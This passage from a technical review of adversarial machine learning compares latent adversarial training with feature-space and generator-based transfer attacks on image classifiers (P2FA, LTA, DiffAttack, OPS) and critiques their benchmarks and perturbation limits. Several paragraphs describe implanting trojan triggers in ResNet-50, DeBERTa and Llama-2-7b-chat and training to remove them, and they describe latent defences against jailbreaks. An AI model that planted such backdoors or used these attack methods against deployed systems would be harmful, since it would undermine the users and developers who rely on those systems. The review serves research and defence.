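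Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, removed most of these differences by training more than 20 methods with the same network, schedule and data, but they did not include SLAT. On CIFAR-10, the single-step method LIET reached 49.99% accuracy under AutoAttack in 2,605 seconds, while the best version of PGD training reached 50.49% in 7,027 seconds. On TinyImageNet, LIET reached 19.88% against PGD's 19.77% and took 40% of the time. The accuracies are not comparable with SLAT's because Pan and Yao used a smaller network than Park and Lee. However, the results show that single-step training can come close to PGD training without perturbing hidden layers, which weakens the case that SLAT's approach is necessary.

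### Defending against attacks absent from training

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) perturb hidden layers to make a model resist failures that its developers did not anticipate. They do not expect an attacker to reach those layers. For their purpose, they consider it an advantage that some hidden states match no real input. A search over hidden states may trigger a failure even when the developers cannot find an input that does.

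For the image test, they implanted eight trojans in a ResNet-50. A trojan is a trigger that makes a network give a wrong label chosen in advance. Four were small patches and four were natural features that already appeared in some images. They then fine-tuned the network on clean ImageNet images for one pass through the data, using PGD on the pixels, PGD on a hidden layer, or random noise in a hidden layer. They tested the result on the trojans and on 18 kinds of attack not used in training.

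Casper and colleagues varied the perturbation limit and plotted accuracy on clean images against accuracy under attack. Every network on the best trade-off curve came from latent adversarial training. They measured improvement by the area under this curve. The improvement was 68% greater than with pixel training for both the 18 attacks and the patch trojans, and 1.5% greater for the natural-feature trojans. These percentages compare improvements in area and are not percentage-point gains in accuracy. Many of the networks trained on pixel attacks became more vulnerable to the new attacks.

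The hidden layer in this test came after all the residual blocks, with only pooling and the final linear layer above it. This puts p close to 1, so the hidden-layer steps take very little compute. Casper and colleagues compared accuracy but did not measure the training time saved. Their choice of a late layer contrasts with Park and Lee's finding that perturbing only later layers leads to collapse, though Park and Lee trained from scratch with a single attack step.

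Casper and colleagues found latent adversarial training harder to configure than pixel training because it was less predictable, it was sensitive to the choice of layer, and they had no principled way to choose the perturbation size. Adjusting the perturbation limit to each unit's typical range made no clear difference. They also kept the perturbed values within the range seen in the current batch, to avoid pushing the network into irrelevant states.

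### Perturbing words as vectors

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. There are no intermediate values between tokens, so an attacker can't change a token slightly, as they could a pixel's brightness. The loss therefore has no gradient with respect to the choice of token, and the attacker has to search among separate combinations. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens, and about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ ways to replace just three tokens in a given 20-token text.

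The model's first operation replaces each token with a vector, called its embedding. The computation after that is smooth, so one backward pass gives the best small change to every entry of every vector, and an attacker can run PGD as on an image. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025), which describes training language models to handle reworded prompts, treats a change to these vectors as a special case of a hidden-layer perturbation. In the cost formula, p is almost zero for this layer, so each step takes nearly as much computation as a full one. The benefit comes from replacing a combinatorial search with a smooth one.

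The altered vector usually won't match any token, because the vocabulary occupies only 50,000 points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Rounding to the nearest token may undo the attack. If the closest other token is at distance D from the original and the perturbation is shorter than D/2, the original token is still the nearest. A longer perturbation may round to a different token, but that token's vector can be far from the altered one and affect the model differently. Finding a text that reproduces the attack is therefore another combinatorial search, which makes inversion much harder for text than for images.

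Training avoids this problem because it doesn't require the text. Casper and colleagues trained DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model, to recognise descriptions of people being injured. They compared perturbing the word vectors with perturbing the third of the model's 24 hidden layers, and tested the classifiers on misleading texts that people had written. Perturbing the hidden layer improved the trade-off between performance on ordinary and misleading texts by 1.1% more than perturbing the word vectors did. For eight implanted trojans, the difference was 1.0%. These gains are much smaller than those for images. Latent adversarial training did better among the models that balanced the two goals most evenly, but not at every point on the trade-off curve.

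Casper and colleagues implanted the same trojans in a text generator, Llama-2-7b-chat, in two experiments, and the results depended on the training data. Training with a perturbed hidden layer removed the trojans more effectively in one experiment, while training with perturbed word vectors was more effective in the other. In some settings, both kinds of training made the trojans harder to remove.

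Newer work chooses the perturbation to produce a particular bad answer. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026), the perturbation pushes a model to agree with statements that describe undesirable personality traits, and the model is trained to resist it. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives the settings for a similar defence against harmful requests, which runs 16 steps of PGD, with an ℓ2 limit of 6, on the word vectors and on layers 8, 16 and 24. Every step has to run through the whole model because it changes the word vectors. Perturbing only layer 24 would have let the search skip the layers below it.

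## Perturbing features and converting them back to pixels: the 2025 P2FA attack

A developer can train directly on perturbed features, but an attacker usually needs an image. In *Pixel2Feature Attack (P2FA)*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) change the hidden features of a surrogate model in several steps and then convert the result back to pixels. They designed the attack to transfer to other models.

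### Why shared features could help an attack transfer

A perturbation built on a surrogate is usually longer than the target model requires, for the same reason as when steering towards a guide image. Under the linear approximation, if θ is the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's, the transferred perturbation has to be 1/cos θ times as long as the shortest one that would fool the target. If cos θ is 0.1, it has to be ten times as long. If θ is 90° or more, the perturbation fails at any length.

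Attackers without access to the target therefore look for directions that affect many networks. Liu and colleagues assume that different networks share critical features. For example, networks trained on the same photographs may all learn to respond to a dog's ears, even if their final layers combine such features differently. Suppressing a shared feature should lower the correct class's score in many of these networks, whereas the gradient of one network's output also reflects that network's quirks.

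The shared direction is usually not the shortest path across the surrogate's boundary, so an attack that transfers well may need a larger perturbation on the surrogate than a minimum-norm attack would.

### Earlier attacks on hidden features

The intermediate-level attack (ILA) starts from an adversarial example made by another attack. It then changes the pixels further to increase the difference between the example's features and the original image's features at one chosen layer. ILA relies on the earlier attack to find a useful feature change.

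Ganeshan, Vivek and Babu (2019), in *FDA*, disrupt features at every layer and need no earlier attack. At each position in a layer, their Feature Disruptive Attack compares every channel's original activation with the average across channels. Activations above the average count as supporting the current label, and the rest count as not supporting it. The attack then changes the pixels to maximise, summed over the layers,

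log ‖non-supporting activations‖ − log ‖supporting activations‖

Ganeshan and colleagues compared FDA with three versions of PGD on 1,000 images, giving every attack ten steps and an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. They measured how much each attack changed the features just before the final layer, using cosine distance (1 minus the cosine of the angle between the original and altered feature vectors). In ResNet-152, the distance was 0.81 for FDA and 0.37 to 0.60 for PGD. The gap was much smaller in Inception-v3, at 0.55 for FDA and 0.41 to 0.51 for PGD.

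Ganeshan and colleagues also reconstructed images from the features. The reconstructions from PGD examples looked much like those from the unaltered images, while those from FDA examples had lost most of the original content. An attack can therefore damage the features much more than a label attack usually does within the same pixel limit. But an attack can change features greatly without affecting what another network relies on, and the researchers acknowledge that not every strong activation supports the label.

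The Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA) replaces this rough division with a weight for every feature. To obtain the weights, the attacker masks random pixels in several copies of the image, computes the gradient of the correct class's score with respect to the chosen layer for each copy, and averages the results. Features that matter in only a few copies largely cancel out. If r is the resulting list of weights and φ(x′) the layer's features, the attack changes the pixels to minimise

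L(x′) = r · φ(x′)

Optimizing this loss lowers the features that support the correct class and raises those that count against it. Later attacks mostly kept the loss and changed how the features are weighted. The Random Patch Attack (RPA) masks patches of several sizes instead of single pixels. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks* (2022) introduced NAA, which estimates each feature's importance by adding up its effect along a path of images.

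Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability*, argue that masking mainly disturbs the large-scale content of an image, while networks also rely on textures and edges. They added noise to an image's fine detail when computing the weights. The resulting attacks, built on Inception-v3, fooled seven other models more often than a baseline without feature weights, and success rates rose as the noise covered more of the detail. Their full method, SAFER, also replaces blocks of the image with blocks from images of other classes. These changes affect only the weights, and the search still takes place in pixels.

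### The argument that many steps amount to one

Liu and colleagues argue that such attacks gain little from taking many pixel steps, because the effect is essentially that of one step in feature space along the direction of feature importance. The loss that Luo and colleagues write out suggests how to derive this. (They define the weights as gradients of the classification loss, but minimising L harms the correct class only if the weights are gradients of its score, as above.) The attacker computes r once and holds it fixed during the pixel search. Since L is linear in the features, its gradient with respect to them is r at every point. If the attacker could move the features directly, T steps of size α would give

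φ(x) − αr − αr − … − αr = φ(x) − Tαr

which is a single step of size Tα.

Pixel steps do not follow this path exactly. A small pixel step against the gradient of L changes the image by −αJᵀr, where J is the Jacobian of the feature map. The features then move by about −αJJᵀr, which need not be parallel to r. In the two-pixel classifier solved earlier, with r = (1, 1), the features move along (100, 1), about 44° away from r. Most of these attacks use only the gradient's signs, which moves the features along (10, 1), still 39° away from r.

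The derivatives in J also change as the image changes. If they were constant, T pixel steps would also add up to one long pixel step, and the argument would hold exactly except for the direction. In deep networks, they are far from constant. Sabour and colleagues could bring an image's features close to a guide's only by recomputing the gradient many times. Repeated pixel steps can therefore achieve much more than one, even when the loss always pushes the features in the same direction.

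The argument is strongest as a criticism of fixed weights. Suppose that the correct class's score is the larger of two features, as in a max-pooling layer, and that the features are 3 and 2. Only the first feature affects the score at the start, so r = (1, 0). A single step of length 3 along r lowers the first feature to 0, but the second feature then determines the score, which is 2. If the attacker instead takes two steps of length 1.5 and recomputes the weights in between, the features fall to 1.5 and 0.5, and the score falls to 1.5. Updating the weights lowers the score further because the second step reduces the feature that has become the larger one.

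An attacker can update the weights without leaving pixel space. Ordinary PGD does this automatically, since every backward pass computes the gradient at the current features. The Feature Momentum Adversarial Attack (FMAA) also updates FIA's weights during the search. The derivation does not cover FDA either, because FDA's loss is not linear in the features. Liu and colleagues have identified a real limitation of attacks like FIA, but that limitation does not require moving the search to feature space.

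### How P2FA works

P2FA has three stages:

1. Compute importance weights for the surrogate's features at a hidden layer.
2. Change the features several times, using feature importance as a guide, to obtain a target feature vector z.
3. Invert z to an allowed image.

Making several changes in the second stage can help only if their directions differ, because steps with the same weights would add up to one long step.

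The third stage is another pixel search, which limits how much of the feature search's result is preserved. If the inversion minimises ‖φ(x′) − z‖², as the guide-image attack of Sabour and colleagues does, its first pixel step follows Jᵀ(z − φ(x)). This step depends on the total feature change, z − φ(x), but not on the path that led to z. In the max-pooling example, the total change lowers both features by 1.5, so the first step of the inversion would push both down, whereas an attack with the fixed weights (1, 0) would push down only the first.

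A tight pixel limit may stop the image's features from getting close to z. The remaining difference then points in nearly the same direction throughout the search, so the inversion behaves much like FIA with different fixed weights, which take account of how feature importance changes along the way. If the features do get close to z, the inversion can also correct them individually. A fixed-weight loss cannot do this because it keeps pushing every feature with no point at which to stop.

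It is not clear that P2FA takes less computation than FIA. By the formula in the previous section, K feature steps and S inversion steps take as much computation as K(1 − p) + Sp full steps, where p is the lower layers' share of the computation in a full step. FIA's pixel steps also skip the upper layers, because its loss depends only on features at the chosen layer, so T of them take as much as Tp full steps. P2FA therefore saves computation only if S is smaller than T by enough to make up for the feature steps and any recomputed weights. Liu and colleagues call earlier attacks inefficient, but they mean that many pixel steps disrupt the features too little, not that the attacks run slowly.

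### The 2026 transfer benchmark

Liu and colleagues report that P2FA transfers better than the best earlier attacks. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) independently tested it alongside many other transfer attacks. They built adversarial examples on ResNet-50 from 1,000 images, with an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255 and, by default, ten steps of 1.6/255. They then tried the images on 12 other models. Three were convolutional networks like ResNet-50, four were vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, and five used defences.

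The baseline, MI-FGSM, adds momentum to PGD-style sign-gradient steps, so each step also reflects earlier gradients. It uses the ordinary classification loss, and most of the feature-based attacks in the benchmark run on top of it. BFA (Blackbox Feature-driven Attack) modifies FIA's loss and takes its weights from images produced during a preliminary pixel attack. The last three attacks in the table are the strongest in their categories. MEF searches for regions of input space where the loss stays high for all nearby images, DRA fine-tunes the surrogate before attacking it, and OPS averages over random transformations and perturbations.

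The table shows the percentage of images that each group of models mislabelled. The averages leave out ResNet-50, the surrogate, because including it raises them. They come from the rates for individual models because a few of the printed averages do not match those rates.

| Attack | Uses a feature loss or feature steps | Convolutional | Transformers | Defended | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
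| MI-FGSM | No | 49.6 | 22.8 | 31.5 | 33.1 |
| ILA | Yes | 55.6 | 25.1 | 29.4 | 34.5 |
| FIA | Yes | 59.1 | 24.7 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
| RPA | Yes | 82.7 | 52.2 | 46.2 | 57.3 |
| P2FA | Yes | 93.2 | 69.5 | 48.8 | 66.8 |
| BFA | Yes | 90.4 | 73.5 | 52.3 | 68.9 |
| MEF | No | 93.6 | 81.6 | 60.3 | 75.7 |
| DRA | No | 96.5 | 82.0 | 82.3 | 85.8 |
| OPS | No | 98.7 | 94.8 | 82.0 | 90.4 |

P2FA fooled the other models about twice as often as MI-FGSM. The older feature-based attacks ILA and FIA beat MI-FGSM by only 1.4 and 3.1 percentage points, and nearly all of that gain was on convolutional networks, so a feature loss alone contributed little. P2FA's advantage over these older attacks therefore also appears in tests its inventors didn't run.

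Moving the steps into feature space is probably not the main reason for P2FA's 30.6-point lead over FIA. RPA gained 21.1 points over FIA by changing only how the attacker masks the image to compute the weights. BFA, which searches in pixels, did slightly better than P2FA overall. P2FA did better than BFA on convolutional networks but worse on transformers and defended models, which suggests that P2FA's feature changes are more specific to networks like the surrogate. Wang and colleagues also conclude that the choice of weights is crucial to such attacks. A direct test of P2FA's principle would change only the space in which the attacker takes the steps, keeping the same weights and updating them equally often.

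The strongest attacks in the table use no feature loss. Wang and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from comparisons between categories, because the methods can be combined. An attacker could, for instance, average a feature loss over the random transformations that OPS uses, but the benchmark does not test combinations.

The benchmark also doesn't give every attack the same amount of computation. Ten steps of MI-FGSM take ten forward and ten backward passes, while attacks such as MEF and OPS compute gradients at many altered images in each step. Wang and colleagues note that many recent attacks gain transferability this way and recommend that future work report the extra computation. The table shows that strong transfer doesn't require feature losses, but it doesn't show which method transfers best for a given number of passes.

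The categories in the table also overlap. Wang and colleagues class LTP as a generation-based attack, but it trains its generator to produce perturbations that push a classifier's features as far as possible from their original values. LTP averaged 75.1% over all 13 models, including ResNet-50, compared with 69.3% for P2FA. It needs training in advance, but each perturbation then takes only one run of the generator.

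Some of the rates for defended models probably include images that those models would have mislabelled without any attack. On the adversarially trained model, even the weakest attacks scored about 40%, and P2FA scored 43.9%. P2FA may have fooled this model on only about 4% of the images, so adversarial training seems to have made the attack almost ineffective.

### Attacks aimed at a chosen label

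Wang and colleagues separately tested attacks that try to produce a particular wrong label, allowing up to 300 steps, but did not include P2FA. Their results are mixed, although they conclude that manipulating intermediate features consistently transfers better than manipulating the final scores. An attack that raises the chosen class's score succeeded 11.2% of the time on average across the 12 models other than the surrogate. Feature space fine-tuning, which strengthens features of the chosen class and weakens those of the original one, averaged 6.3%.

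Another method, Clean Feature Mixup, reached 32.4%. It mixes the adversarial image's features with those of unaltered images while computing the gradient, so that the attack doesn't rely too heavily on the surrogate's own features. Its result supports using hidden features to make gradients more general, but the attack still changes pixels. L2T, which learns which image transformations to apply at each step, reached 53.0% without a feature loss.

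### Success at a fixed limit and the size of the perturbation

The benchmark's limit of 16/255 is twice the usual ℓ∞ limit for white-box tests. Changing every channel of a 224-by-224 image by this amount gives a PSNR of 24 decibels and a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 24.3, compared with a median of 0.09 for the perturbations SuperDeepFool found for an undefended ImageNet classifier. Transfer attacks use much larger perturbations partly because the perturbation direction computed on the surrogate model is a poor match for the target model's.

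An attacker who cannot query the target cannot tell when the target's output label has changed. The attacker therefore cannot stop at the smallest successful perturbation, and has good reason to use most of the limit. If one attack could fool the target with a change of 2/255 and another needed 15/255, the benchmark would count both as successes. P2FA's higher success rate means that it is stronger than FIA at 16/255, but does not show that it can succeed with smaller changes.

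At this limit, nearly every attack succeeds on the surrogate, ResNet-50, so success rates there cannot distinguish an attack that barely crosses the decision boundary from one that goes far beyond it. I-FGSM, which is MI-FGSM without momentum, fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of the images, and P2FA fooled it on all of them. Surrogate success rates are also a poor guide to transfer. FGSM, which takes a single step, fooled ResNet-50 on only 49.2% of the images but fooled the other 12 models more often than I-FGSM did (28.7% versus 21.7%).

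Researchers could measure perturbation size by shrinking each finished perturbation until the target model classifies the image correctly again. This would take only a few forward passes per image, and the smallest scale that still fooled the model would give an upper bound on the change each attack needs. Repeating the benchmark at smaller perturbation limits would be a stricter test, because an attack may choose a different direction under a tighter limit. P2FA might lose its lead at 4/255 or 8/255, since *BlackboxBench* found that the related attacks FIA and NAA need a larger limit to be effective.

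## Searching the latent space of an image generator: the 2026 Latent Transfer Attack

*Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack, LTA, that searches the codes of the image generator Stable Diffusion for adversarial examples that transfer to other models. This search always yields an image, unlike P2FA's search over hidden features. LTA fools vision transformers and defended models more often than P2FA does, but it takes longer and changes the pixels more.

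### How the attack works

Stable Diffusion includes an encoder and a decoder, together called its autoencoder. The encoder turns a 256-by-256 image, which has 196,608 channel values, into a code of 4,096 numbers. LTA leaves both networks unchanged and adjusts the code in 150 steps:

1. Decode the current code z into an image G(z).
2. Make four copies of the image. Resize each to a random size between 224 and 288 pixels, using a randomly chosen interpolation method, and crop it near the centre.
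3. Run the copies through the surrogate and average their classification losses.
4. Run backward through the surrogate and the decoder to get the gradient for the code, and update the code with Adam, a standard gradient optimiser.
5. After every tenth step, slightly blur the difference between the current code and the original one.

The random resizing matters because the decoder produces 256-pixel images, while most classifiers take 224-pixel ones. A perturbation that works at only one size might fail after resizing. The blurring removes small artefacts that build up in the latent code.

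PGD clips each image to its pixel limit, but LTA only adds a penalty for exceeding 16/255. It minimises

−(average loss over the copies) + 10 · (average excess)

where a channel's excess is the amount by which its change goes beyond 16/255, or zero if the change is smaller. This penalty is weak. Halving the correct class's probability raises the classification loss by ln 2 ≈ 0.69, which is about what it costs to exceed the limit by 18/255 in every channel of every pixel. Shaar and colleagues chose a penalty because clipping the image and encoding it again would disturb the code, and because no limit on the code corresponds neatly to a limit on pixels. Those reasons apply during the search. Clipping the finished image would take almost no computation, and a further test would show how many of the attacks still succeed.

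Although the code has 48 times fewer numbers than the image, each step takes more computation than a pixel step because LTA carries the gradient back through the decoder as well as the surrogate. In total, LTA runs 600 copies forward and backward through the surrogate and 150 codes forward and backward through the decoder, while MI-FGSM needs only ten passes in each direction. Some of the extra computation comes from the number of steps and copies, which a pixel attack could also use.

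### Transfer and running time

Shaar and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs using ResNet-50 as the surrogate. They report an average success rate of 89.9% for LTA and 83.4% for P2FA. Both averages include ResNet-50 itself, which the table leaves out. The table divides the other models into four convolutional networks, four transformers and five defences. GI-FGSM is a version of MI-FGSM that takes a few large preliminary steps to set its momentum. The times are for one image on a Tesla V100 graphics card.

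| Attack | Seconds per image | Convolutional | Transformers | Defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GI-FGSM | 0.53 | 62.9% | 29.6% | 29.8% |
| BFA | 2.15 | 91.6% | 72.8% | 47.9% |
| P2FA | 22.71 | 94.5% | 68.1% | 44.0% |
| LTA | 38.14 | 90.9% | 86.5% | 70.8% |
| DiffAttack | 68.42 | 50.0% | 41.9% | 41.6% |

LTA outperforms BFA and P2FA only on the transformers and the defended models. On convolutional networks, which resemble the surrogate, it does slightly worse than BFA and 3.6 percentage points worse than P2FA. Its largest gain on a single transformer is on ViT-B/16, which it fooled 71.3% of the time, compared with 49.5% for BFA and 39.4% for P2FA.

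LTA did particularly well against defences that clean an image before classifying it. It succeeded 63.9% of the time against DiffPure, which adds noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model. The best of the other attacks, DiffAttack, succeeded 35.5% of the time. Against the adversarially trained model, LTA succeeded 57.6% of the time, but even weak attacks succeed about 40% of the time there.

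BFA is a more useful comparison for running time than P2FA because it transfers about as well in about a tenth of the time. LTA takes 18 times as long as BFA and scores 13.7 points higher on transformers and 22.9 points higher on defended models. But Shaar and colleagues did not run BFA or any other pixel attack for 38 seconds with more steps or random transformations, so the gain may not all come from searching codes.

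### DiffAttack's longer search

*Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced DiffAttack, the slowest attack in the table. It also uses Stable Diffusion, both the denoising network and the autoencoder. Stable Diffusion normally starts from a code of pure noise and removes the noise in steps. DiffAttack encodes a photograph, runs five of these steps in reverse to get a partly noisy code, and optimises that code for 30 iterations. Each iteration runs the five denoising steps forward, decodes the result and classifies it, so the search takes 150 denoising steps forward and 150 backward.

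The loss has three parts. The first rewards images that the surrogate mislabels. The second spreads the generator's attention evenly over the picture so that it doesn't concentrate on the object named in the text prompt, on the theory that confusing the generator will help confuse other models. The third preserves the picture's layout by keeping a second set of attention maps close to their original values.

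Chen and colleagues found that the Latent Transfer Attack needed 29.9 seconds and about 14 gigabytes of memory per image on an RTX 3090 graphics card, compared with 0.2 seconds and 0.3 gigabytes for MI-FGSM. PerC-AL, a pixel attack that limits visible colour differences, was even slower at 44.8 seconds and hardly transferred to other models.

To test what the generator contributes, Chen and colleagues removed it and changed the pixels directly for the same number of iterations, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. Ten other models then classified 74.5% of the images correctly on average. Using the generator without the attention loss meant to confuse it made the attack stronger, lowering accuracy to 66.5%. On four defended models, accuracy was 68.0% without the generator and 46.9% with it. However, the pixel version had a limit of 16/255 and the generator version had none, so larger changes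 may explain part of the difference. The pixel version was also weak for a pixel attack, since ordinary MI-FGSM lowered the ten models' accuracy to 60.6%, below the 65.4% for the complete DiffAttack.

Altering the text prompt that guides the generator, a more compact description of the image than the code, did not help either. When Chen and colleagues tried this, the other models kept an accuracy of 80.1%, because the prompt gave the attack too little control over local detail.

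DiffAttack takes longer, but its changes are harder to notice. In a user study by Shaar and colleagues, people judged 57.0% of its images to be unmodified, three times the share for LTA. The changes can still be substantial. In one example from Zheng's *Latent Magic* (2023), DiffAttack altered a vegetable in the middle of a photograph beyond recognition and removed a watermark from the background.

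### Perturbations beyond the stated limit

Shaar and colleagues give 16/255 as LTA's pixel limit, but their image-quality figures show that the attack does not keep to it. If no channel of an image changes by more than 16/255, the mean squared change is at most (16/255)², and therefore

PSNR ≥ 20 · log₁₀(255/16) ≈ 24.05 decibels

LTA's images have an average PSNR of 22.26, so some must be below 24.05. Every image below that value has at least one channel outside the limit. The average alone does not show how many images this affects.

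The next table converts each average PSNR into a typical change per channel, on the 0–255 brightness scale. The typical change is the root mean square, which gives extra weight to large changes. The last column is the share of images that people in the user study took for originals.

| Image | PSNR (decibels) | Typical change | LPIPS | Judged original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2FA | 26.92 | 11.5 | 0.232 | 11.5% |
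| BFA | 26.88 | 11.5 | 0.271 | – |
| GI-FGSM | 25.86 | 13.0 | 0.323 | 19.2% |
| DiffAttack | 23.31 | 17.4 | 0.124 | 57.0% |
| LTA | 22.26 | 19.7 | 0.235 | 19.0% |
| Encoded and decoded, no attack | 25.98 | 12.8 | 0.118 | – |

LTA's typical change is 1.7 times P2FA's. It is larger than 16 even though 16 is supposed to be the maximum for any channel.

Much of the change comes from the autoencoder, whose compression discards fine detail that the decoder can't restore exactly. Encoding and decoding an image without any attack changes a channel by about 13/255, as much as GI-FGSM's whole perturbation. This reconstruction error amounts to about 42% of LTA's mean squared change. If it is unrelated to the search's changes, the search accounts for a typical change of about 15/255.

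An attacker could avoid most of the reconstruction error by keeping the original photograph and adding only the difference between two decoded images:

x′ = x + G(z′) − G(z)

Here z is the photograph's original code and z′ is the altered one. With this change, clipping the result to 16/255 would remove less of the perturbation. Shaar and colleagues submit G(z′) itself, so their images contain both kinds of change.

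Zheng searched the codes of the same autoencoder in 2023 and found that decoded images rarely stay within a pixel limit. One of the paper's examples looks almost unchanged, although its largest channel change is 0.82 of the full brightness range. Zheng therefore proposes measuring how much similarity an attack removes beyond what encoding and decoding already removed. SSIM measures similarity by comparing local brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images. It is 0.843 after encoding and decoding and 0.742 after LTA, a further loss of 12%. P2FA has no autoencoder, so its SSIM of 0.765 counts as a loss of 24%. By this measure, LTA changes an image half as much as P2FA, even though its final image is less similar to the original. The measure is useful for studying what the search adds to the reconstruction, but someone who receives the image sees the changes from both.

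### A limit with almost no effect

Shaar and colleagues also ran LTA with nominal limits of 4/255, 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255. Average success stayed between about 89.5% and 89.9%, while image quality fell slightly as the limit rose. They conclude that attacks with smaller limits can transfer about as well.

But encoding and decoding alone pushes most images past the two smaller limits before the search begins. Keeping every channel within 8/255 requires a PSNR of at least 30.1 decibels, and 4/255 requires at least 36.1, but images that are only encoded and decoded average 26.0. Success is stable because the penalty hardly constrains the search. Removing it raises average success only from 89.9% to 90.3% and lowers PSNR from 22.26 to 22.06.

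Blurring the code limits the perturbation much more than the penalty does. The table shows results for several versions of LTA, and the averages include ResNet-50.

| Resized copies | Penalty | Blurring | Success | PSNR (decibels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 96.8% | 19.87 |
| Yes | No | No | 98.1% | 19.31 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 98.2% | 19.76 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 81.9% | 23.09 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 89.9% | 22.26 |

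Versions of LTA that change the pixels more succeed more often. The version with the smallest perturbations has an average PSNR of 23.09 decibels and still exceeds the 16/255 limit on at least some images, yet its success rate is slightly below P2FA's 83.4%. This version lacks the resized copies, which probably help transfer for reasons besides perturbation size, so its result doesn't show how well the full LTA would do with smaller perturbations. But no version in the experiment combines LTA's high success rate with an average PSNR that the limit would allow.

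Success and LPIPS distance from the original also rise steadily as the search is extended from 50 to 200 steps. Unlike a minimum-norm attack, LTA keeps optimizing for a higher surrogate loss after the label has changed, so additional passes move the image further from the original.

The choice of surrogate also affects perturbation size. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, LTA's average success was 98.4%, 19.1 points above the best competing attack. Shaar and colleagues attribute this to VGG-16's simpler and more general features. But the adversarial images had an average PSNR of 18.75 decibels, which corresponds to a mean squared change more than three times the maximum possible within the limit. The competing attacks that used pixel limits had average PSNRs between 24.9 and 27.8 decibels. VGG-16's features may well help, but a perturbation of that size could produce much of the gain by itself.

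LTA's 6.5-point lead over P2FA therefore does not come from a comparison at the same pixel limit. P2FA would need a limit of roughly 27/255 instead of 16/255 to match LTA's typical change, and it would almost certainly fool more models at that limit. A fair test could give P2FA the larger limit or clip the pixel changes in LTA's finished images to 16/255.

*A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (2025) compares a latent-code attack with pixel attacks of several sizes. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the target, a pixel attack succeeded 5.2% of the time at 4/255, 15.4% at 8/255 and 43.4% at 16/255. The latent-code attack succeeded every time, a large advantage given that its SSIM of 0.781 was almost the same as the pixel attack's 0.788 at 8/255. However, the test covers only one target, and the paper describes the pixel attack only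 as "traditional". The pixel attack's low success rates suggest that it was much weaker than BFA or P2FA.

### Smooth changes and visibility

PSNR alone may be unfair to LTA, because it ignores how a change is arranged across the image. A gentle shift in brightness across a wall and a fine speckle over the same area can have the same PSNR, though one may be much easier to see.

Shaar and colleagues examined the arrangement of the perturbations with the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. Low frequencies correspond to gradual changes across the image and high frequencies to changes from one pixel to the next. Averaged over 100 images, LTA's perturbation was more concentrated in the low frequencies than that of any other attack. Its changes also followed the objects in the picture, whereas those of P2FA and GI-FGSM looked more like an even texture.

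This could help explain LTA's results against defences that clean the image. Without harming the picture, a filter can remove fine speckle more easily than a gradual change that follows an object's outline. Shaar and colleagues also suggest that different architectures share a sensitivity to such changes. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, since the experiments do not vary frequency while holding perturbation size fixed. For example, stronger blurring of the code lowered success from 97.8% to 82.3%, but it also made the perturbations smaller. Limiting a pixel attack to low frequencies, at the same PSNR as LTA, would directly test whether the decoder is needed.

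LTA does better on LPIPS than on PSNR. By LPIPS, its images are about as far from the originals as P2FA's and closer than those of BFA and GI-FGSM. Zheng objects to judging attacks by measures that rely on a trained network, because an attack may distort the features used to compute the distance.

In the user study, eight people viewed images one at a time, 50 from each of four attacks and 50 untouched photographs, and decided whether each was original or modified. They accepted 91.5% of the untouched photographs as originals, but only 19.0% of LTA's images, 19.2% of GI-FGSM's and 11.5% of P2FA's. The smoother pattern may have kept LTA's larger changes from being more noticeable than those of the pixel attacks, but it did not hide them. Because the participants never saw the original beside the altered image, they judged whether a picture looked natural, not how much it had changed. Shaar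 and colleagues describe the study as too small for a definitive ranking.

### Comparison with OPS

Shaar and colleagues did not test LTA against OPS, the pixel attack that led the 2026 transfer benchmark by Wang and colleagues. That benchmark also used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and many of the same targets, which allows a rough comparison of the two attacks. The two groups used different photographs, but their results for P2FA are within 1.5 points of each other on nearly every shared model. The main exception is NRP, a defence for which the two groups averaged the results differently.

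| Targets | LTA | OPS |
|---|---|---|
| Three convolutional networks | 89.0% | 98.7% |
| Four transformers | 86.5% | 94.8% |
| Four defences, without NRP | 69.2% | 79.3% |

OPS scored higher on all 11 of these targets, and Wang and colleagues limited its pixel changes to 16/255. An attack can therefore transfer well to transformers and defended models without searching through an image generator or making changes as large as LTA's.

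OPS is not necessarily faster than LTA, though. In *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026), a variant of OPS computes, at every step, one gradient for the current image and one for each combination of a random perturbation and a random image transformation. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that OPS succeeds more often and needs less computation than earlier attacks, but that paper predates LTA. Which of the two is faster depends on how many combinations OPS uses, and finding out would require timing both on the same hardware.

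## Attacks that measure change in features instead of pixels

A larger pixel change is not always easier to notice, as the 2026 user study of the Latent Transfer Attack suggested. This is because pixel norms don't measure how a change is arranged. For example, brightening every channel of a 224-by-224 photograph by 20/255 has the same ℓ∞ size (0.078), ℓ2 length (30.4) and PSNR (22 decibels) as randomly raising or lowering each channel of each pixel by 20/255, but only the random change looks like noise.

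*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) notes that ℓ2 and PSNR also do not match human perception of blurring and small spatial shifts. Several groups have therefore limited the change in a network's features instead, letting the pixels change as much as that limit allows.

### Changing an image's style

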